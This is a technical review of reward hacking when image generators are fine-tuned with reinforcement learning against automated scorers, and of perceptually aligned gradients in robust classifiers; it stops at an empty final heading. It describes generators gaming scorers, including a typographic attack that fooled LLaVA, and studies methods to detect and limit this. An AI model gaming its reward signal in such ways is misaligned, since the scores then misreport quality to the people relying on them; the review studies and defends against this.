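*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). DDPO treats each denoising step as a decision in which the generator produces the next image, $x_{t-1}$, from the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, $x_t$. The reward is zero until the last step, when the scorer rates the finished image.

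This works because many samplers add a little random noise at each step. The network predicts a mean $\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t)$, and the sampler draws $x_{t-1}$ from a normal distribution around it with variance $\sigma_t^2$. No one can easily compute the probability of a whole picture, but the probability of each step has a simple formula. The gradient of the average score is then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \Big].$$

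For a normal distribution, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the mean is $(x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta)/\sigma_t^2$, where the numerator is the noise that the sampler added. DDPO subtracts the prompt's average score from each image's score and weights this derivative by the result. Each update therefore moves the mean towards noise that led to above-average scores and away from noise that led to below-average ones. The update doesn't use the derivative of the score.

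Black and colleagues generated 256 pictures per round and used them for several updates. After the first update, the pictures come from a slightly outdated generator, so DDPO weights each denoising step by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It also clips this ratio, which removes the incentive to push it more than 0.0001 from 1 in a single round.

### What the generator learned from scores alone

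DDPO, trained against the aesthetic predictor with 45 animal prompts, turned Stable Diffusion 1.4's naturalistic pictures into artistic drawings. Black and colleagues also used it to maximize the size of images after JPEG compression. The generator added fine noise and sharp edges, and with more training its pictures lost all recognizable content. Clark and colleagues got much the same result with DRaFT, using the gradient of a similar reward. Almost any fine noise makes a JPEG file larger, so chance differences between sampled pictures are enough to guide training without the reward's gradient.

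Another experiment used LLaVA, a vision-language model, as part of the scorer. LLaVA described each picture, and a language network measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description contained. This made pictures of animals riding bikes or playing chess follow their prompts much better. The generator could apply what it learned from easier prompts to harder ones, so training worked even for "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original generator never got right. Nearly all the pictures also became more cartoon-like, although the target did not directly reward this.

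When prompts specified a number of animals, the generator often wrote text loosely resembling the number instead of drawing that many animals. For example, it wrote "sixx ttutttas" above a picture of eight turtles. LLaVA treated the text as evidence of the count. This is a typographic attack, in which text inside a picture changes how a network interprets the rest. The lettering is visible and far larger than the perturbations used in ordinary adversarial training, so a scorer robust to those could still be fooled by it.

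Over-optimization also appeared on a held-out scorer. When Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward with four prompts, the aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" began to fall within 25,000 scored pictures. They considered the effect mild. For their main comparisons, they had no automatic safeguard and chose by eye the last checkpoint before the pictures deteriorated.

### Does hiding the gradient help?

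Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) hypothesized in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* that reward-gradient methods are more prone to reward hacking. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with 1.5 million prompts, comparing their own policy-gradient method with two reward-gradient methods, ReFL and DRaFT. On test prompts from the same collection, the original model had an ImageReward score of 0.170, compared with 1.290 for ReFL, 0.845 for the policy gradient and 0.818 for DRaFT. Human raters preferred the policy-gradient pictures to those from DRaFT and ReFL. ReFL's pictures had excessive detail and high-frequency noise.

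This isn't a clean test of the hypothesis. ReFL reached a much higher score, so its pictures may look worse simply because it optimized further. DRaFT is a fairer comparison because its score was close to the policy gradient's, and its aesthetic score was lower, 5.645 against 5.918. But only the policy-gradient run kept training on ordinary captioned images, which holds the generator near its starting point. When Zhang and colleagues removed this extra training from their method, its pictures became grainy and less realistic too. The difference between DRaFT and the policy gradient could therefore come from the extra training rather than the gradient.

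ReFL's aesthetic score was 5.845, slightly above the original model's 5.783, despite the visible noise, so a comparison based only on that held-out scorer would have missed the problem. The model trained with the policy gradient still lost some variety. After it was trained on ImageReward, the people in its pictures had a less balanced range of skin tones than before.

The earlier linear example gives a cleaner estimate of what hiding the gradient can do. There, matching the signs of all 786,432 weights raises the score by 3.1. Suppose an optimizer knows only the scores. It adds independent random noise to every value of a picture, records the score, and repeats this $N$ times. It then guesses that a weight is positive if higher values in that position tended to go with higher scores. All the other values blur the effect of any single one, and the chance of guessing a sign correctly is about

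$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{N/786{,}432}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 256 pictures, one round of DDPO, this is 50.7%, and a pattern built from the guesses raises the score by only 0.04. With 50,000 pictures, a typical number for a whole DDPO run, it is 60%, and the gain is about 0.6. Getting 90% of the signs right takes about 1.3 million pictures.

So hiding the gradient makes this attack much slower but not impossible. Some features of real generators make it easier than in the example, and others make it harder. Stable Diffusion adds its sampling noise to a compressed image with only 16,384 values, which leaves fewer signs to learn, but its decoder may be unable to draw the required pattern.

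*Explore or Converge?* (2026) instead attributes reward hacking to optimizing the same final score at every denoising step, as if all steps contributed equally, which encourages shortcuts such as repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns. DDPO also applies one score to every step, so this explanation would cover methods with and without the scorer's gradient. But it can't fully explain reward hacking, because DRaFT-1 takes its gradient through the last step alone and still turned animals into abstract textures in Kang and colleagues' test.

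### Flow-GRPO and the dispute over KL penalties

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, worked out how to give a flow-matching sampler the randomness that policy gradients need. For a step of size $h$ from time $t$ towards the finished image, their sampler computes

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\Big] + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\;\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is fresh random noise. Substituting $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ and the correct prediction $v_\theta = \epsilon - x_0$ reduces the inner bracket to $\epsilon$, the noise in the image. The sampler therefore removes a little more of the old noise than usual and puts new noise in its place. With small enough steps, this leaves the distribution of images at every time unchanged. Each step is again a draw from a normal distribution, which gives GRPO the probabilities it needs. Training uses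 ten steps per picture to save time, and the finished generator uses the usual 40.

Liu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Training it on GenEval, a benchmark in which an object detector checks whether a picture has the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, raised accuracy from 63% to 95%. With a text-recognition program as the scorer, the accuracy of written text rose from 59% to 92%. Four held-out quality scores, including the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, stayed about the same. These runs used a KL penalty. Without it, training on PickScore left image quality intact but made the pictures for each prompt nearly alike.

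GRPO clips probability ratios as DDPO does, but the clipping can fail. GRPO-Guard, a later variant, reports that the ratios in flow-matching models tend to fall below 1, so the upper limit rarely stops an excessive update towards a high-scoring picture. It rescales the ratios so that the limit works again. This restrains how fast the generator changes in one round but does not change which pictures the scorer rates highly.

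Researchers disagree about how much a KL penalty achieves. Liu and colleagues found that a penalized run could match an unpenalized run's score without losing image quality if it trained for longer, which would mean the penalty does more than early stopping. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that runs with and without the penalty looked similarly hacked at comparable scores. Training on GenEval alone soon gave them pictures with the right objects but plain or missing backgrounds. Adding HPS as a second target produced richer scenes and delayed the problem but did not eliminate it.

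He, Ye and colleagues (2025) report figures in *GARDO* that partly support each side. They trained the same Stable Diffusion model on GenEval with another reinforcement-learning method, DiffusionNFT. Without a penalty, the model reached a GenEval score of 0.94 in 400 steps, but the held-out preference score HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 5.66. With a penalty, it took 1,200 steps to reach 0.90, and HPSv3 was 10.04. The penalty therefore made a large difference to HPSv3 at nearly the same GenEval score, but it did much less for diversity, which fell from 21.84 to 13.70 with the penalty and to 11.78 without it.

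### Four training targets for Janus-Pro

Reward hacking without the scorer's gradient occurs in autoregressive generators as well as diffusion models. Hong and colleagues studied one called Janus-Pro, which builds a picture as a sequence of discrete codes. It samples each code from probabilities that depend on the prompt and the codes so far, and a decoder turns the codes into pixels. Policy gradients suit this design because each sampled code has a known probability.

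They trained separate copies of the generator for about 3,000 steps on HPS, on an object detector, on a multimodal judge of whether a picture matches its prompt, and on HPS and the detector together. Each run mostly improved the scores closest to its own target. Training on HPS raised the aesthetic score but made pictures less faithful to their prompts, and its measurements began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or the multimodal judge produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with lower aesthetic and preference scores. Combining HPS and the detector gave steadier gains, but the colours were still oversaturated.

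All four runs produced pictures with structural faults. Tennis rackets had impossible shapes, limbs were duplicated, and one picture showed a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues suspected that none of the scorers penalized such faults reliably and tested this on their 202 pairs of clean and faulty pictures. For each pair, a scorer earned one point for rating the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie.

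| Scorer | Clean picture rated higher | Ties | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Alignment judge | 39 | 149 | 0.56 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 0.80 |

Guessing would get 101 pairs right on average, give or take about 7. HPS is within that range, so the test gives no good evidence that it detects these faults. The aesthetic predictor did worse than guessing, so a generator trained on it might even be rewarded for adding faults. The detector and the alignment judge usually gave both pictures the same score. A scorer that can't distinguish a sound tennis racket from a warped one doesn't reward the generator for drawing it properly, whether or not training uses the scorer's gradients.

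ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own scorer. It asks Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, whether a picture contains unrealistic faults, and the score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". An automatic procedure rewrites the question while the model's weights stay fixed. It collects pictures that the model misjudges with the current wording, has a language model propose improvements, and keeps the wordings that work best. This required only about 200 example pictures. Hong and colleagues do not say whether they kept those examples separate from the test pairs, so 0.80 may overstate the accuracy on new pictures.

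The effect on training is better evidence, because a different model, GPT-4o, scored the results on the WISE benchmark. For the 1-billion-weight Janus-Pro, HPS training alone raised realism from 0.355 to 0.452 despite the saturated colours and distorted objects, so training on a flawed scorer can still improve a weak generator overall. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism further, to 0.576, while the aesthetic rating fell from 0.612 to 0.547.

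The larger version, with 7 billion weights, started at a realism of 0.547. HPS training lowered this to 0.475, while training with both HPS and ArtifactReward raised it to 0.661. A plausible reason for the drop under HPS alone is that the larger model started with fewer faults for HPS to correct and more realism to lose. The small model's gain is also less certain than it looks from the WISE figure, because its score for faithfulness to reality on another benchmark, EvalAlign, fell from 0.764 to 0.757 after HPS training.

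### Penalizing only the suspicious pictures

A KL penalty on every picture also holds back good ones. GARDO, He and colleagues' method, applies the penalty only where the training score looks untrustworthy. It checks each picture with two further scorers, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, which the generator is not trained to satisfy. Since the scorers use different scales, GARDO converts each score into a win rate $w$, the share of other pictures in the batch that score lower. The suspicion value is

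$$U(x) = w\big(r(x)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[w\big(r_1(x)\big) + w\big(r_2(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $r$ is the training score and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the other two. A picture that beats 95% of the batch on the training score but only 20% and 30% on the others has $U = 0.70$. GARDO starts by penalizing the tenth of the pictures with the highest values and adjusts this share during training. A picture that the other scorers rate higher than the training scorer does gets a negative value and escapes the penalty.

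Besides using the gate, GARDO regularly replaces the reference generator with a recent copy of the one in training, so the penalty doesn't keep pulling the trained generator back to its original abilities. It also rewards variety, but only in pictures with above-average scores. It multiplies the advantage of each such picture by its distance from the most similar picture in its group, measured with the features of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network.

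He and colleagues compared the methods after 2,000 training steps on GenEval:

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.6 |
| GRPO with a penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.5 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned the task as well as the unpenalized run and kept most of the original model's quality on HPSv3 and PickScore, neither of which was used in training. The diversity figure is weaker evidence because it relies on the same DINOv3 features as the bonus. Without the bonus, diversity was 19.98 and HPSv3 8.61, so the gate and the updated reference produced only part of the improvement. With DiffusionNFT instead of GRPO, GARDO's diversity was 14.57, well below the original model's.

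Loosening the penalty also let the generator learn tasks the original model could hardly do. The original drew ten objects correctly 1% of the time. After training on pictures of one to nine objects, the generator did so 38% of the time with GARDO, 28% with GRPO and no penalty, and 9% with GRPO and a strong penalty on every picture.

The gate depends on the other scorers being right where the training scorer is wrong. This is likely when the target is an object detector, since a ruined background may lower the aesthetic predictor's or ImageReward's score without affecting the detector's. It is less likely with a target such as HPS, because scorers trained on human preferences can share a bias towards strong colour or fail to penalise the same warped racket. If all three rate a faulty picture highly, $U$ stays near zero and the penalty never applies.

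### Retraining the scorer against the generator

The scorer can also change during training. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, describe Adv-GRPO, which corrects the scorer whenever the generator seems to have outsmarted it. They collected reference pictures from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, and compared the average scores of the two sets. If the pictures from the generator in training overtake the references, Adv-GRPO takes this as a sign of reward hacking and updates the scorer $R_\phi$ to reduce

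$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log R_\phi(x_{\text{ref}})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{gen}}}\big[\log\big(1 - R_\phi(x_{\text{gen}})\big)\big].$$

Updating the scorer raises the scores of reference pictures and lowers those of generated ones. The generator then continues training with GRPO on the updated scorer. For PickScore, Mao and colleagues retrained only the last two layers of the image network.

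On Stable Diffusion 3, Flow-GRPO raised PickScore from 21.70 to 22.82, and Adv-GRPO raised it to 22.78. With a KL penalty, Flow-GRPO reached only 21.84. Twelve expert raters preferred Adv-GRPO's images to Flow-GRPO's for image quality in 70% of comparisons. Since the two methods had nearly equal PickScores, this advantage must come from something PickScore doesn't measure well. Against the original Stable Diffusion 3, Adv-GRPO won 72.6% of comparisons for aesthetics but tended to lose on image quality, which the raters judged partly by the absence of distortions.

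Adv-GRPO and norm-bounded adversarial training both train a scorer on images that exploit it, but they correct different weaknesses. Norm-bounded adversarial training makes a scorer robust by training it to keep its output stable under the worst change in the fixed set $\Delta$. Adv-GRPO trains the scorer to give lower scores to whatever the generator currently produces, with no limit on how far those images differ from any others. It can therefore correct a bias toward oversaturated colour, which lies far outside $\Delta$. But it doesn't specifically prevent invisible perturbations from changing the score, and it corrects only exploits that the generator has already found.

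Retraining also changes what PickScore measures. It originally estimated which picture people would choose, but each update makes it partly a measure of resemblance to Qwen-Image's output. If the generator learned to make pictures that people liked better than the references, the improvement would set off the same trigger as reward hacking.

Mao and colleagues went further and replaced the preference scorer with DINOv2, an earlier version of DINOv3. They froze it and trained a small classifier on its features to tell reference pictures from generated ones, using both whole images and random patches. Raters preferred the resulting pictures to the original model's for aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons, and this time quality and agreement with the prompt also improved. The classifier was not trained on human preference ratings, so its standard of quality came entirely from the choice of reference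 pictures. With anime or science-fiction references, the same procedure moved the generator towards those styles.

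## Drawing images with a single classifier, ordinary and robust

DRaFT, DDPO and their successors all combine a scorer with a generator that has already learned what pictures look like. When the pixels are optimized directly, the content comes only from the scorer. Most experiments of this kind use an image classifier. A classifier returns one score for each class, so its score for "dog" can be used as a scorer for dogs.

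Optimizing an image to raise an ordinary classifier's "dog" score increases the score quickly, but the result is a grainy version of the starting image. With an adversarially trained classifier, the image comes to look like a dog. This contrast is the main evidence for perceptually aligned gradients, and researchers have proposed several explanations for it.

### The first observation

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, came across the contrast between ordinary and robust classifiers while studying how adversarial training lowers accuracy. They computed how a classifier's error on an image would change with each pixel value and displayed these derivatives as a picture, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. The picture looked like random speckle for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained ones it showed edges and other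 features that a person would consider relevant. This held for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet.

They then changed a test photograph over many gradient steps to raise the network's error, allowing much larger changes than those used in training. The ordinary networks produced noisy copies of the photograph, while the robust networks produced pictures that often looked like members of another class.

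Tsipras and colleagues explained this by invariance. Adversarial training makes a network's output stable under tiny changes that people also ignore, so the features it still uses should be closer to the ones people use. This explains the missing speckle well. It is a weaker explanation of why the remaining gradient draws a dog, because a network could ignore every invisible change and still respond to large, visible shapes that mean nothing to a person.

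### From a random seed to a picture

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this observation to generate images. Their scorer for ImageNet was a ResNet-50 they had trained against perturbations of Euclidean length up to 3, using seven gradient steps to find each one.

Gradient ascent is deterministic, so the variety among the pictures has to come from the starting image. For each class $y$, they computed the average $\mu_y$ of its training images and the covariance $\Sigma_y$, which records how pixel values vary together, and drew a random seed

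$$x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_y, \Sigma_y).$$

For large images they estimated these quantities at a quarter of the resolution and enlarged the seeds afterwards. Such a seed can carry the typical colours and rough layout of a class but hardly any detail. The final picture is

$$x = \arg\min_{\|x'-x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x', y),$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the classifier's probability for class $y$ rises. The procedure follows the gradient in small steps and, whenever the image ends up further than $\varepsilon$ from the seed, pulls it back to that distance. For ImageNet, Santurkar and colleagues took 60 steps of size 1 with $\varepsilon = 40$.

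An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A distance of 40, spread evenly over them, would change each value by about 26/255, while the largest perturbation in training would change each by about 2/255. The gradient therefore remained useful at more than ten times the distance over which the classifier was trained to keep its output stable.

The resulting pictures were recognizable and varied, and the published samples were chosen at random. The classifier used to make them labelled only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Earlier attempts to draw with ordinary classifiers had needed either extra terms that penalize unnatural images or a separately trained generator.

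To measure quality, Santurkar and colleagues used the Inception Score, which passes the pictures through another classifier and computes

$$\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\big]\Big).$$

The score is high if that classifier is confident about each picture and the pictures together cover many classes. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's pictures scored 259.0. BigGAN, then the leading generator, scored 233.1, and real photographs scored 331.9. On CIFAR-10, the robust classifier scored 7.5, below BigGAN at 9.22 and real photographs at 11.2.

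The ImageNet result does not mean that the pictures were better than BigGAN's. They scored 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4 on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower. Santurkar and colleagues gave a plausible reason for the disagreement. Their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which often transfer between networks, so the classifier behind the Inception Score is likely to be very confident about them. Here a held-out scorer gave too high a score to pictures made with another network's gradient, even though that network was robust.

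### Filling gaps, sharpening and converting

The same classifier can repair a damaged picture. Santurkar and colleagues replaced a patch of 60 by 60 pixels, about 7% of the image, with the image's average colour. They then minimized

$$\mathcal{L}(x', y) + \lambda\,\big\|(x - x')\odot(1-m)\big\|_2,$$

where $x$ is the damaged picture and the mask $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. Lowering the first term adds features of the class, and the second term penalizes changes outside the patch. The method needs the correct label $y$, which the classifier can usually predict from the damaged picture. Many repairs looked much like the originals. Some failures were plausible pictures that differed from the original, and others were plainly wrong. There was no numerical score for these repairs.

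For super-resolution, the task of adding detail to a small picture, Santurkar and colleagues enlarged pictures eightfold by repeating pixels, then raised the score of the correct class while keeping the result within a small distance of the enlarged picture. They measured a peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as the squared error against the true picture falls, of 21.53 decibels, compared with 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, a standard way to enlarge images. The difference is larger than the statistical uncertainty but corresponds to only about 5% less squared error. The visible gain was in sharpness, mostly in the parts of the picture that identify the class, but pixel blocks from the starting picture remained visible.

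Converting images from one class to another revealed a weakness that robustness doesn't remove. A classifier trained only on horses and zebras, and robust to perturbations of limited Euclidean length, could add or remove stripes. A second classifier, robust to perturbations that change each pixel by a limited amount, apparently associated "horse" with blue sky, so its conversions of zebras to horses failed. A blue sky is a large, visible feature, so this is the same kind of error as a preference scorer rewarding saturated colour, which adversarial training also doesn't remove.

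### Other routes to the same gradients

All of these classifiers were trained adversarially, so the effect might have come from that procedure rather than from robustness. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) therefore repeated the experiments with randomized smoothing. Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$ and changed the image to raise the smoothed score of a target class, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. The total change was again limited to a Euclidean length of 40.

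The pictures took on features of the target class, as with adversarial training, while an ordinary network added only grain. They often lacked coherence; a picture of a solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes. At a noise level of $\sigma = 1$ the procedure tended to draw a single object, while at $\sigma = 0.25$ it scattered parts of the object across the picture.

This rules out adversarial training as the only cause. But Kaur and colleagues also trained the underlying network on noisy images, as is usual for smoothing, so their main experiments don't separate the effect of averaging the gradient from that of the noisy training.

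Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, asked how much robustness the effect requires. They trained several copies of a network on CIFAR-10, each against perturbations up to a different maximum size, and attacked each copy with a ten-step gradient search. The table gives the percentage of test images each copy still classified correctly.

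| Largest change per value in training | No attack | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 90.95 | 34.33 | 4.53 |
| 2/255 | 90.88 | 50.76 | 14.41 |
| 4/255 | 89.79 | 61.28 | 27.30 |
| 8/255 | 87.25 | 73.99 | 47.37 |

Even the copy with the weakest adversarial training had gradients that looked aligned with the image. When Aggarwal and colleagues allowed changes of up to 32/255 per value, the weakly trained networks also turned some cats into dogs and some trucks into cars. They concluded that aligned gradients do not require high robustness. The weakest copy was indeed not very robust by the usual CIFAR-10 standard, since it classified fewer than 5% of images correctly under an attack of 8/255. But under an attack of 4/255 it classified a third of them correctly, while the ordinary network classified almost none. The experiment therefore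 shows that a little robustness is enough, but leaves open whether gradients can be aligned without any.

One of their tests measured how well the networks located birds in photographs, rather than how their gradients looked. They used the networks' heatmaps to draw boxes around the birds, and counted a box as correct if it overlapped the true one enough. An ordinary network located 60.4% of the birds. Training against the smallest perturbations raised this to 77.9%, but a perturbation limit four times larger lowered it to 69.9%, so training for more robustness did not always improve localization.

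Several other methods give similar gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained an ImageNet classifier only on unaltered photographs, with a penalty on the size of its input gradient. The classifier identified 51.6% of images correctly under an attack of 4/255, against 56.1% for a leading form of adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training. Its gradients resembled the input images and were hard to tell by eye from those of the adversarially trained network. The penalty worked only with smooth activation functions. In a ResNet-50 with the ReLU function, whose slope jumps at zero, accuracy on unaltered images collapsed and robustness barely improved.

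*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes networks whose outputs for any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between those inputs. With a suitable loss, their gradients point towards the nearest real example of another class, again without adversarial training. Sandoval-Segura (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, also found the effect in networks that assign a class to each pixel rather than to the whole image, and used them to fill gaps in pictures.

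These methods all limit how strongly the output can react to small changes, so the effect probably does not depend on the details of any one training procedure.

### Training for aligned gradients directly

If robustness produces aligned gradients, the reverse might also hold. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training classifiers to have aligned gradients without showing them any perturbed images. Their loss was

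$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{t}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\; g(x,t)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, $f_t$ is the score for class $t$, and $g(x,t)$ is the direction in which image $x$ should change to look more like that class. The cosine compares only directions, so the added term does not penalize large gradients.

No one knows the correct direction $g$, so Ganz and colleagues tried several substitutes. The simplest was $g(x,t) = r_t - x$, which points from the image to a representative $r_t$ of the target class. The representative could be one arbitrary training image, the average of the class, or the most similar image from a sample of the class. A more principled choice came from a diffusion model. Such a model can estimate the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, with or without a given class,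 and Bayes' rule gives

$$\nabla_x \log p(t \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid t) - \nabla_x \log p(x).$$

The right-hand side is the direction that makes an image more typical of the class, minus the direction that makes it more typical of images in general.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the percentages of correctly classified test images were as follows.

| Training | No attack | Attack of Euclidean length 0.5 | Attack of 8/255 per value |
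|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| Adversarial, limit on Euclidean length | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| Adversarial, limit per value | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

Training for aligned gradients gave much of the robustness of adversarial training. A larger weight $\lambda$ made the gradients look better aligned and the network more robust. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the method classified 66.0% of images correctly under the Euclidean attack, compared with at most 46.3% for adversarial training. The benefit may shrink on harder tasks, since Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues describe the gains as small on TinyImageNet, which has more classes.

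Given the one-image result, some of the robustness may come from making gradients consistent between images rather than meaningful. If the gradient of a score points straight at a fixed picture $r_t$ from everywhere, the score can depend only on the distance to $r_t$, so an invisible pattern unrelated to that picture cannot raise it. Training the gradients to match fixed but meaningless pictures would help separate the two explanations.

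Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a classifier to concentrate its gradients on the edges in each photograph, without penalizing the gradients' size, and robustness on ImageNet improved significantly. The edges of a cat photograph contain no information about how to turn the cat into a dog, so constraining where the gradient lies can improve robustness even without specifying what the gradient should draw.

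### Slopes that the data never test

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the most developed explanation. It starts from the idea that natural images occupy a thin, curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible arrays of pixel values. Making a dog's ears longer moves an image along this surface, while adding speckle moves it off.

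A two-dimensional example shows why this matters. Let each "image" consist of two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and suppose that all natural images lie on the line $v = 0$. Cats sit at $u = -1$ and dogs at $u = 1$. The scorer is

$$s(u,v) = a\,u + b\,v,$$

and training should make it return $-1$ for cats and $1$ for dogs. Any scorer with $a = 1$ does this perfectly. The slope $b$ across the line never affects the output on a training image, because $v$ is always zero there. The training error therefore has zero derivative with respect to $b$, and gradient descent leaves $b$ at whatever random value it started from.

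If that value is 5, the reward gradient is $(1, 5)$, which points almost straight off the line. Moving a cat only 0.39 along this gradient, to about $(-0.92,\ 0.38)$, raises its score from $-1$ to $1$. The result is still a cat in the coordinate that matters, with some off-line noise, but it has a dog's score. Moving along the line to a real dog would take a distance of 2.

Now add independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to both coordinates during training. The expected squared error becomes

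$$(a-1)^2 + \sigma^2\,(a^2 + b^2).$$

The noise penalizes both slopes equally, but only $a$ helps to fit the labels. The minimum is at

$$a = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}, \qquad b = 0.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, the gradient is $(0.8,\ 0)$, and following it from a cat leads along the line to a dog. Penalizing the size of the gradient directly has the same effect, and so does adversarial training with perturbations of limited Euclidean length, because the worst perturbation does more damage when $b$ is large. As with the earlier linear scorer, smoothing after ordinary training would change nothing, so in this example Kaur and colleagues' result depends on training with noise.

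Srinivas and colleagues made the connection exact for small changes. Let $P$ be the projection onto the directions that stay on the manifold at an image $x$. The share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold is

$$\rho = \frac{\|\nabla f(x) - P\,\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}.$$

For very small random noise, the output changes by the dot product of the gradient and the noise. So $\rho$ also equals the average squared change caused by the off-manifold part of the noise, divided by the average squared change caused by all of the noise. A network is comparatively insensitive to off-manifold changes exactly when its gradient points nearly along the manifold. In the example, $\rho$ falls from 25/26 to 0.

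Lying on the manifold is not quite enough, because some natural changes to an image, such as a different background, have nothing to do with its class. Srinivas and colleagues therefore separate the signal, meaning the parts of an image that carry information about the label, from the rest. They proved that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie on the manifold of the signal alone. They propose that perceptually aligned gradients are the ones that lie there, and that robust training brings real networks closer to this ideal.

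The proposal predicts that as the robustness penalty grows, sensitivity to off-manifold changes should fall first, since that doesn't worsen the fit. Sensitivity along the manifold should fall later and reduce accuracy. To test this, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of robust training at many strengths. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They split random noise into its on-manifold and off-manifold parts and measured how much each changed the classifier's output.

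The results matched the prediction for all three kinds of training. Ordinary networks were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. Moderate robust training reduced off-manifold sensitivity and left on-manifold sensitivity roughly constant. With very strong robust training, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. In a further experiment, the letter A was placed beside handwritten digits as an irrelevant distractor. An ordinary network already reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in a robust network.

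This is good evidence, though not proof, that robust training acts mainly on off-manifold directions, at least at moderate strength. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous argument for why real networks behave like the linear case. The autoencoder also only estimates the manifold, and errors in that estimate could put some noise in the wrong category.

### How researchers judge alignment

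Most of these experiments rely on someone judging pictures by eye. Ganz and colleagues call alignment a qualitative trait. They judge it by changing an image to raise the score of a class and checking whether the changes look like that class. Santurkar and colleagues used random samples, which reduces the risk of picking flattering cases. A blind test, in which people name the class of a picture without knowing the target, would be stronger evidence.

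Judging a gradient by eye also conflates two properties. A gradient can resemble the input image, as in the displays by Tsipras and colleagues, or repeated steps along it can add features of a chosen class. Generation requires the second property, so a gradient that only outlines objects already present would have the first property but might fail at generation.

Srinivas and colleagues measured the quality of a classifier's gradients numerically rather than judging it by eye. They used LPIPS to measure how similar the classifier's gradient looked to the gradient of the log probability of images in a class, as estimated by a diffusion model. The similarity rose with robustness up to a moderate level and then fell, so more robustness does not always give better gradients. Pictures of the gradients showed the same pattern, with only those near the peak looking meaningful.

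A high similarity on this measure may partly reflect natural-looking texture rather than information about the class. By the formula that Ganz and colleagues used, a perfect classifier's gradient is a class-specific direction minus a general one. The comparison by Srinivas and colleagues includes only the class-specific direction, which also contains whatever makes an image look natural in general. The measure also relies on LPIPS, which depends on the features of an ordinary network.

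### Recent work on the cause

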